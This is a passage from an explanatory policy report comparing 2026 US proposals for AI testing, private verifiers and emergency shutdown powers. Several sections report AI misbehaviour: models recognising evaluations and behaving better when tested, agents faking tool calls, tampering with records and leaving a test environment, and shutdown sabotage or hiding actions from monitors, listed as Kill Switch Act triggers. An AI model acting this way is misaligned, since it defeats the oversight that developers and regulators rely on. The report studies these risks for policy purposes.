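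The NSA would then share security guidance, which the provider could ignore. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Like S. 2938, the bill would not let officials block a release because of what they found.

A provider that skipped the checkpoint would have seven days after a notice from the attorney general to withdraw the model and give the NSA access, or it would owe at least $100,000 a day. A company that sells access through its own servers can easily withdraw a model, but one that has published the weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The fine is also oddly worded, because it would run for as long as the model is available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance", and the bill gives the NSA no deadline for issuing that guidance.

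In the autumn, Warner introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, with Sens. Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It appears to be a separate bill rather than an amended S. 5061, because it has a different title and Warner introduced the July bill alone. It is unclear whether he means it to replace the July bill. In an interview reported by Grube (2026) in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, Schatz argued for setting AI safety rules before something "horrifying" happens.

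### A duty of care with government auditors

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed a looser approach, a duty of care, before their talks stalled. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, for example, though no statute lists every precaution they must take. According to a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan, the plan would have let the commerce secretary demand proof of such precautions and send auditors to check.

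This would cover dangers that nobody had thought to test for. It would also cover a company's conduct, so a developer that carelessly gave its agents internet access might be in breach even if its model had passed every evaluation. The weakness is the word "reasonable". Reuters could not establish what the negotiators meant by it, and a developer might not find out until it was in a dispute with the government. Auditors sent at the secretary's discretion might also never visit some companies, whereas S. 2938 would require every covered developer to join the program.

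The negotiators also discussed giving the federal courts a role in any government attempt to block a model. Trump suggested on 14 September that he wouldn't sign new rules, saying existing powers were enough.

Maria Cantwell long supported voluntary standards but has since moved toward compulsory ones. Her framework of 7 October would have NIST write safety standards and require continuous testing by government and independent experts, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Independent auditors would verify that a developer met the safeguards before it released a covered model. This requirement is closer to a pass-or-fail test than anything in S. 2938 or S. 5061. Cantwell could return as chair of Senate Commerce in January, so her framework may matter more next year than the stalled negotiations.

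### Voluntary testing

CAISI, which tests models only with the developer's agreement, began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025 to reflect the administration's shift from safety toward rapid growth, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). No statute establishes the center, so he didn't need a vote in Congress, and a later secretary could change its mission without one.

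In early June 2026 the White House added Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. By August, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators were complaining about it. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, says the administration had responded haphazardly to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and had opaque standards for judging whether a model endangered national security. The senators belong to the opposition, but developers have reason to share their complaint about opaque standards, because a company deciding whether to submit a model will want to know what officials might object to.

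Two bipartisan Senate bills would strengthen voluntary testing. The Future of AI Innovation Act would create test beds at the national laboratories and give CAISI a legal basis, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The TEST AI Act would have NIST and the Energy Department run a pilot test bed to improve the measurements used in testing. The Senate Commerce Committee approved earlier versions of both bills in 2024, but neither became law. The TEST AI Act never received a floor vote, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations*.

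| Plan | Who tests | When | Could officials refuse a release? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (lapsed) | The developer, using the government's test | Before deployment, with up to 90 days for review | Yes | Up to $1 million a day; prison for knowingly defying a ban |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | No fixed schedule, but the developer must be taking part before it deploys | No | At least $1 million a day |
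| S. 5061 | NSA | From at least 21 days before release | No | At least $100,000 a day |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Government auditors | When the commerce secretary sends them | Under discussion, with a role for the courts | Not reported |
| CAISI and Executive Order 14409 | Federal testers | By agreement with the developer | No | None |

Voluntary testing can start without a new law, and a company that trusts the testers may tell them where to look. But the company with the most to hide can decline to be tested. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad group of organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, made this argument in a letter to senators on 16 September. They asked for mandatory independent evaluations and for binding safety standards written by the government. S. 2938 would make testing mandatory but would not set standards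 for a model to meet.

### Which risks a test can measure

Testers can measure some of the dangers these bills address reasonably well. They can check whether a model can break into a practice network, or compare how much progress people make on a biology problem with and without its help. Even these tests are better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out. A model that fails to break in might succeed later with a better prompt, more computing time or new software tools.

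Rare behavior is harder to catch. Suppose a model sabotages its operator's work in one task out of 10,000. In 1,000 test runs, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it even once. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will sabotage about 100 of them. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on situations where the model is more likely to misbehave, but they have to guess which situations those are.

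Laboratory tests are the wrong way to assess some of the risks listed in S. 2938. How much a model erodes healthy labor markets, for example, depends on its price, how employers use it and how many rival models exist. The Energy Department could test whether a model can do an accountant's work, but that wouldn't show how many accountants will lose their jobs. Economists could answer that question better with employment data after the model is released.

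### Models that recognize a test

A test is useful only if the model would behave much the same outside it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

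A second study suggests that some models also change their behavior when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model doesn't think it is being tested.

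Both studies used models that are now more than a year old. The evidence from this summer's Hugging Face incident is more recent and more troubling. The agents tampered with records, as Painter told senators, partly by faking tool calls, the logged commands an agent uses to operate other software. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though they described the faking as small in scale. Testers who rely on such logs could credit a model with work it never did.

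The MeriTalk article describes a letter in which ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, concluded that Congress could not rely on "what are clearly risky testing protocols" at the companies. The same kind of escape could happen at a federal laboratory that gives a model hacking exercises, and S. 2938 sets no containment rules for the department's own tests.

These problems strengthen the case for giving testers a model's weights, which would let them examine its internal activity or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. S. 2938 and S. 5061 would both provide the weights, whereas a company in a voluntary program can offer more limited access. S. 2938 also calls for "blind model evaluations" but doesn't define them. If the term means that testers don't know whose model they are examining, this would reduce bias, but the model could still recognize that it is being tested.

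### Staff and money

The Energy Department's main advantage is its 17 national laboratories, which employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the 2024 Energy Department bill. The staff know a great deal about nuclear weapons and supercomputers, and they already handle classified data. Far fewer of them are likely to have tested a frontier model for deception, and AI companies compete to hire those who have.

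S. 2938 authorizes no money and gives the department no special hiring powers. Earlier proposals were more realistic about the need for money and staff. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have authorized $50 million and let its new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. The House's June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.

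The FRONTIER Act defines a very large developer as one that spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Even at $100 million a year, CAISI's whole budget would be about 3% of that. Government testing could still be workable, because testing a model costs much less than building one. But a program without its own funding would probably depend on the developers' own tests. Putting the work in the Energy Department would also duplicate some of what CAISI does. The Preserving American Dominance bill avoided part of this problem by having other agencies lend staff to the new office.

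### Delay and competition with China

According to WLRN, Trump has argued that restrictions on AI companies could benefit China, and asked on social media whether industry leaders had ever before called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Whether testing would do such harm depends largely on how long it takes.

Under S. 5061, a company could give the NSA its model while finishing its own checks, so the 21-day requirement might not delay the release. The 2024 bill's 90-day review would have been a significant delay in an industry where developers release new models several times a year, and a second review could have doubled it. The delay under S. 2938 is the hardest to judge. Developers need no clearance, but the department could keep asking for more material, and a company that had not yet supplied it would be out of compliance. A deadline for the department's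 requests would reduce this risk without weakening the tests.

S. 2938 would apply to foreign developers because it would bar anyone from deploying a covered system in US commerce without taking part in the program and supplying the requested materials. A Chinese company selling access to Americans would in principle face the same rules as OpenAI, although the Energy Department would have trouble enforcing them against a company that only posted its weights online. American companies would be at a clearer disadvantage abroad, where their rivals could launch without giving the US government anything.

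The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported a slower pace of development in September, which suggests that they would accept a few weeks of testing. Their support doesn't show that they would accept a long delay that applied mainly to their own companies, because they may have expected their competitors to slow down too, and a US testing law would not bind a Chinese developer in its own market.

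## Audits by licensed private verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, private examiners would do much of the work that S. 2938 and S. 5061 give to federal testers. Developers would choose and pay these examiners. The bill describes two separate jobs, which press accounts often treat as one.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company follow its own safety plan? | Are the plan and the company's other safety work good enough? |
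| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Examiner | Any competent outsider with no financial ties to the company | An independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the under secretary |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Starts | One year after enactment | One year after the under secretary licenses the first available IVO |
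| Payment rules in the bill | The fee can't depend on the result | None |

A company that grows into either tier later would have at least 90 days to hire an examiner.

### The compliance audit

Birch, the middle-sized of the three invented developers above, would need only the compliance audit. Its auditor could see unredacted safety documents and interview staff, but Birch could require the auditor to read sensitive material on Birch's premises and take no notes. The auditor would report whether Birch had "substantially complied" with its plan, explain any important departures, and assess whether the managers responsible for the plan had enough authority to carry it out.

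Birch would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general would see only the redacted version, even on request. The House text is inconsistent about the under secretary, who would receive an unredacted copy under one clause and a redacted one under another.

A company with a weak plan can easily pass this audit. If Birch promised to test its models for biological risks once a year and did so, the auditor would have no grounds to object, even if annual testing was far too infrequent.

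### Licensing and hiring a verifier

Cedar, the largest of the three developers, would also need an IVO. Suppose an invented firm called Elm wants the job. Elm would apply to the under secretary with a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would get problems fixed, and how its staff and subcontractors are qualified. The under secretary could license Elm only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

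The bill leaves the definition of independence to regulations, and the organizations with the most experience may have trouble meeting a strict one. Apollo Research ran its anti-scheming study jointly with OpenAI, and METR relies on developers for access to their models. A definition loose enough to include them might also admit firms with much closer ties to AI developers.

Once Elm had a license, Cedar could hire it and negotiate a fee. Elm could request any records, systems and interviews it reasonably needed, and Cedar would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day for refusing. Cedar could impose security rules, but only narrow ones to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Elm's report would have to describe any important limits Cedar placed on the work.

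Elm would also examine the risks of models that Cedar used only internally. This comes close to what Hobbhahn asked senators for in September.

### What counts as safe enough

Elm would judge whether Cedar's safety work achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. It doesn't specify how to measure the benefits or the risk.

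Suppose Elm expects Cedar's model to bring its users $20 billion in benefits over the next year and sees a 1% chance that it will cause an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths. At $13 million per life, close to the value US transport officials use, the expected loss is $1.3 billion, far less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the chance of the accident were 15%, the expected loss would be $19.5 billion and the model would still pass.

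Few people would accept a 15% chance of 10,000 deaths in exchange for better software. The bill doesn't require Elm to calculate the risk this way, and another verifier might give much more weight to a disaster or count only some of the benefits. Two competent verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The under secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to specify the method. Until the method was specified, Cedar would have a reason to hire the verifier whose method it preferred.

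Cedar would also make the initial decision to release a model, because the bill doesn't require a verifier's approval first. ARI objects that this leaves the cost-benefit analysis to companies with "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems".

### From a report to a referral

Suppose Elm finishes a critical report on 1 June. It must send the report to Cedar and the under secretary at the same time, so Cedar can't ask for changes to the final version before officials see it, though the bill doesn't stop Elm from showing Cedar a draft. Cedar must tell Elm by 15 June how it will carry out the recommended fixes, and Elm then has up to a week to give its opinion on whether they are adequate. By 1 July, Cedar must send that opinion to the under secretary with a summary of the findings, and publish its own summary with a redacted copy of Elm's report.

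If Elm concludes that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, for instance because the model has developed a new ability, it must send a supplemental report within seven days rather than wait for the next six-monthly one. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, to check Elm's findings or to follow up on an incident.

If Elm determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary would then consider an emergency order, which the next section covers. The 72 hours start when Elm makes its determination, not when the first warning signs appear, so a verifier reluctant to upset its client could keep studying the problem without missing the deadline.

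The bill is weakest when a verifier finds a serious problem that isn't an imminent catastrophe. Cedar could face fines for failing to hire a verifier, withholding records, missing a report or misrepresenting what it had done, but the list of violations doesn't include leaving the problem unfixed. One clause requires the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, so it may not give officials any power over developers.

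Cedar would still have reasons to act, since customers could read the published summary and an injured person's lawyer could use an ignored warning as evidence of negligence. But a company racing a competitor might accept those risks. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed and promoted the IVO model, wants the government to have more ways to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's November revision would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

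### What changed from the June draft

According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the June draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have a licensed IVO check whether the developer followed its plan and whether the plan was adequate. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that these audits would have taken place twice a year.

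In July the sponsors separated compliance audits from assessments of safety plans and reserved licensed verifiers for the top tier of developers. Under the June draft, a licensed firm would have examined a developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years twice a year, and judged the quality of its safety plan. The July bill would subject the same developer to one compliance audit a year by an unlicensed auditor, and would not require any outsider to judge the plan's quality.

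Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but thinks a developer should enter the top tier by crossing either the revenue or the spending threshold. That change would add labs that spend heavily but earn little to the tier.

### An office created in one line

In the first 180 days, the new under secretary's office would have to write rules for safety plans, for licensing verifiers and for deciding which changes to a model or plan are significant, and set up confidential channels for reports. It would then license the verifiers, review developers' incident reports and settle each dispute over redactions in IVO reports within 30 days.

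The bill creates this official in one line of its definitions, under which the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary. It has no section establishing an office, authorizes no money and grants no special hiring powers. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The June draft gave the licensing job to CAISI, an existing body that the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention. That draft would have let CAISI collect fees from verifiers and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

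This under secretary would need only the commerce secretary's approval, whereas the president nominates the Commerce Department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. Senators would therefore have no confirmation hearing at which to ask how the nominee would define independence or acceptable risk, the two most important choices the bill leaves open.

The secretary could lend staff to the office, and Congress could fund it in a later spending bill. Even so, the system would start slowly. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 August. If the first license took another six months, Cedar would have until about the end of February 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until August 2029. The bill sets no deadline for the first license, so if the under secretary never issued one, the duty to hire a verifier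 would never begin.

ARI similarly warns that the private market would take years to set up, while the override of state laws would take effect immediately. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits from 2028. Compliance audits under the federal bill would start at about the same time, but it would be perhaps another year and a half before a licensed verifier reported on whether companies' plans were adequate.

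Trahan's revision would establish an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and expand independent verification. The published descriptions don't give a budget for the office.

### The case for private verifiers

Private firms can pay more than the government, and King expects them to attract former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and experts from government AI safety institutes. They can also change their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. King thinks technical standards written into the bill would soon be out of date as models changed.

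The idea of competing private regulators comes partly from a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. In their "regulatory markets", the government would set goals and licensed firms would compete to find the best ways to meet them. Anthropic's draft bill also relies on evaluators whom developers pay. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, expects competition to produce better methods, as long as verifiers are accountable for results. Fathom has a stake in the reputation of this approach, though it says it takes no money from AI companies.

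Competition could also make verifiers worse. King argues that no developer would want a verifier known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charged more than its rivals. This is probably right, but a developer might also avoid a verifier known for finding expensive problems. Car buyers benefit from competition among mechanics because they suffer if the brakes fail, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm are not the verifier's customers and can't switch to a better one.

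The stronger argument is that a verifier would see much more of a company than a government tester who received only the model. Elm could find out whether Cedar's managers had ignored a warning or its engineers had switched off monitoring to meet a deadline, which a test of the model would not reveal.

Private auditing also has the support of both large developers and safety advocates, Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. But Rep. Gottheimer has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, and he wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X.

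### Lessons from Enron and the credit rating agencies

Accountants have long faced a conflict of interest because they depend on the companies they audit. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 partly because of its false accounts, cost investors as much as $74 billion, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also audited Sunbeam and Waste Management, two other companies involved in accounting frauds. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen more for consulting and other services than for the audit.

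Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited, and made the lead partner on each audit rotate off after five years. It also required a company's independent directors, rather than its managers, to hire the auditor.

The FRONTIER Act would also create an overseer, but its text has none of the other three protections. Elm could advise Cedar on building a safety program and then assess that program, unless the under secretary's conflict-of-interest rules prohibited it. The bill's own rules on payment and financial ties cover the compliance auditor, whose job is more routine, but not the IVO. Its sponsors could fix this by applying those rules to both.

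*The Inspector*, an unsigned blog post about the June draft, compares the IVO system to the one that failed in 2008, presumably meaning the credit rating agencies. Banks paid these agencies to rate mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities later defaulted. This is a closer parallel to the adequacy assessment than Enron is, because an accountant checks records of past events against detailed rules, while a rating agency, like an IVO, judges the risk of a future failure. If failures are rare, a lenient judgment can look correct for years.

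Recruitment is another problem, because testing for dangerous abilities takes skills that AI companies pay very well for. An examiner who hopes to work at Cedar next year may hesitate to embarrass it. thesythesis.ai's *The Auditor*, a blog post on the same draft, goes further and argues that anyone able to examine a frontier model could also help build one, so every qualified examiner either came from an AI lab or could work at one. That claim is too sweeping, since someone can audit a company's management without being able to train a model.

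A shortage of qualified firms would cause problems even if every examiner were honest. Amuse on X worries that a few assessors could become a bottleneck for the whole industry. The verifiers would also have few clients, because the top tier probably includes fewer than ten companies. If Elm assessed only two of them and earned the same fee from each, losing Cedar would cost it half its income. Even Arthur Andersen, which had thousands of clients, failed to stand up to one of them.

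### What would keep a verifier honest

The strongest safeguard is the threat of losing a license. The under secretary would have to revoke Elm's license if it broke important parts of its approved plan, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. Elm would also lose its license if a model it had verified fell short of the acceptable level, unless Elm had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that Cedar failed to make. This rule gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but they might list every conceivable one, which could make the serious warnings harder to notice.

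Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources and audit their own staff and leadership for independence. The head of each assessment would sign a statement that the report was accurate and the firm had no conflicts of interest. The bill bars verifiers from knowingly misleading anyone in their reports, but its fines apply only to developers. A dishonest verifier would risk its license and possibly prosecution under the general law against lying to the government.

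A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except when its willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Even then, victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and the claim would fail if the verifier had followed the bill and the under secretary's rules. Immunity should encourage firms to enter the market, since a single catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt a verifier that had done careful work. But it would also remove the threat of negligence suits, a threat that gives financial auditors a reason to be careful.

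The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs existed, how independent they were, whether they could meet demand and what kept new firms out. It could recommend changes but not impose them. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, when there might be one licensed IVO or none.

Congress could deal with the payment problem more directly by charging developers a fee and letting the under secretary assign the verifiers. In 2010, the Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would choose the agency that gave a security its initial rating. The final law replaced that plan with a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

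## Powers to stop or shut down a model

A verifier who finds an imminent danger can only report it. Most of the proposals let a judge or a cabinet secretary decide whether to halt the model. The federal government has also forced a company to take models offline without any new law.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The Commerce Department, citing national security, had ordered it to keep the models from foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic blocked Americans too, to make sure it complied. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft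 AI bill would let Washington block?*.

The legal basis was export control. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Its rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. It is unclear which provision the June letter relied on. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review of agency actions, so companies have few grounds to challenge them.

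Export controls are an awkward tool for AI safety because they govern who may receive a technology, so they couldn't by themselves stop an American company from running a dangerous model with an American staff. The June order also came with little justification. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had effectively shut the models down "without any public explanation".

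### Five ways to halt a model

The table runs roughly from the narrowest power to the broadest.

| Proposal | Who decides | Required finding | Speed and length | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk of catastrophic harm by one of three routes | Not reported | Oppose the request in court |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | The government | The model is unsafe, on terms still under discussion | Not reported | Sue in federal court |
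| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Immediate; up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Department hearing, then court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A listed incident has occurred | Immediate; no end date | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, by passing the law | None for individual models | A pause until a new agency exists; a permanent ban on superintelligence | Dispute the law or its definitions |

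### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

The draft bill that Anthropic confirmed in October would let Commerce ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on roughly the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

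Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to critics of the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the newsletter writer thezvi. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace hazards, but thought such a substantial power needed safeguards against abuse. He acknowledged the complaint that the draft required too much proof from the Commerce Department, and agreed that the standard couldn't be so high that the power was never used. The draft would let a judge stop a company from using a model internally as well as from releasing it.

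The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers, so the government could probably repeat what it did in June.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. According to Baker Botts, it was still an early, private text in November.

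Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed a different role for the courts, in which the government could block a release and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. The model would stay blocked while the company sued, whereas customers could keep using it until a judge acted if the government had to go to court first.

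Anthropic reportedly objected to giving Commerce "an ongoing injunction power" in the Senate bill. An injunction is an order to do something or stop doing it, but it isn't clear what "ongoing" meant. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a short item relaying anonymous sources from the news outlet Punchbowl, reports this objection and says disagreements with Anthropic put a nearly finished agreement on hold.

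Courts might restrict AI development even if Congress does nothing. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, according to thezvi.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt a model without a judge's approval. An order could cover the model's development, release or internal use, in whole or in part. For example, the secretary could cut off one group of customers, or suspend the model only until the company fixed a safeguard. Any frontier developer could receive an order, including a heavily funded lab with no revenue, although such a lab would have no licensed verifier to warn the secretary about it.

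The House text would allow two kinds of order. One, a provisional order, would require only a "preliminary determination" of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would normally have to warn the company and let it respond or fix the problem first, but could skip this by explaining in writing that there was no time. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days.

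A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. The order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time. If the secretary had published methods for judging such risks, the finding would have to include a technical assessment using them. The emergency provisions don't require the secretary to publish any methods, so a secretary who published none would not have to include this assessment.

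A company would have 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but could also choose the hearing officer.

After a final order, the company could sue in the same Washington district court, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. If a provisional order simply expired, no court could rule on whether the secretary had good grounds for it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the power is unconstitutional.

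Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. Cedar, the largest of the invented developers, has average revenue of about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not deter it. The threat of prison probably would, because anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed others to, could be imprisoned for up to 10 years.

These emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could probably still send a letter like the one in June, which cited national security and concerned foreign access. To challenge such a letter on this basis, a company would have to persuade a court that the government's real reason was a catastrophic risk.

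### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. The department would also consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These could matter if a hospital or power company depended on the system.

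The homeland security secretary could order any of the required actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
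- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

Only the last kind requires harm, and its thresholds are far below the FRONTIER Act's. But the bill does require an incident, and a dangerous ability alone is not enough. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, is therefore misleading when it says the power applies to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

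Incidents during structured testing don't count either. OpenAI could have argued that this exception covered the Hugging Face attack because it began in a test, though the agents had left the test environment by the time they reached Hugging Face.

An order would have no end date. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the secretary didn't reply within five days, that would count as a refusal. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

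### Banning superintelligence

The Sanders–Casar ban and pause would stop development by statute, without requiring anyone to show that a particular model was dangerous. A company would have no individual order to appeal, but it could dispute whether the law covered its system or challenge the law itself.

This approach avoids the need to recognize a danger in time, but it would stop work on models that turned out to be harmless. Because the pause would last until the government had set up a new federal agency, opponents of AI development might have a reason to delay the agency's funding or the confirmation of its leaders.

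Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. It is unclear what its terms are or whether he has introduced it.

### A warning on a Monday

In this hypothetical case, the verification system is already running. On Monday 1 October, Elm, the invented verifier, reports that one of Cedar's models gives detailed help with making a pathogen. Customers have found a way around the model's safeguards, but there are no known victims.

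Under Anthropic's draft, Elm would report to Commerce, which could go to court that day because biological weapons are on the list. Press accounts give no deadline for the judge to rule. If the ordinary federal rules applied, the judge could issue a temporary restraining order, normally lasting up to 14 days, that evening without hearing from Cedar. A judge who wanted to hear from Cedar first would have to leave the model running until then.

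Under the FRONTIER Act, Elm would refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who must consult the under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on Tuesday and Cedar requests a hearing on Wednesday. The main dates would be:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October | The provisional order takes effect |
| 5 October | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
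| 2 November | Deadline for the secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 9 November | If the decision came on 2 November, the provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| 31 January | A final order issued on 2 November expires unless the secretary renews it |

If the secretary took the full 30 days to decide, Cedar couldn't ask a court to review the evidence until 2 November, a month after the first order. The court would then have 10 days to set a schedule, but would have no deadline for ruling. Filing a lawsuit would not put the model back online.

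Under the Kill Switch Act, Elm's warning probably wouldn't be enough to stop or shut down the model, because the model has a dangerous ability but there has been no covered incident. The bill also gives verifiers no role, so Elm might not tell Homeland Security.

Suppose Elm also found that the model had hidden some of its actions from Cedar's monitoring during normal use. That would be a covered incident, and if Homeland Security learned of it, the department could order a shutdown on Monday. Cedar would have until Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. If it filed on Wednesday, the department would have until the following Monday to answer. Cedar could petition the appeals court until 30 November, and the model would stay off unless the court intervened or the department relented.

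### Political misuse and due process

An administration that can switch off a company's main product could use that power to punish a critic or win a contract dispute. This concern is realistic because earlier this year the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the two sides were arguing over how the military could use the company's AI. The day after signing the designation, a Pentagon under secretary wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close here" in their contract talks, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

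A federal judge temporarily blocked the designation, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported, and a court later struck down the blacklisting, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The dispute was about government contracts, not a shutdown, but it suggests that courts can restrain an abusive order if they get to review it.

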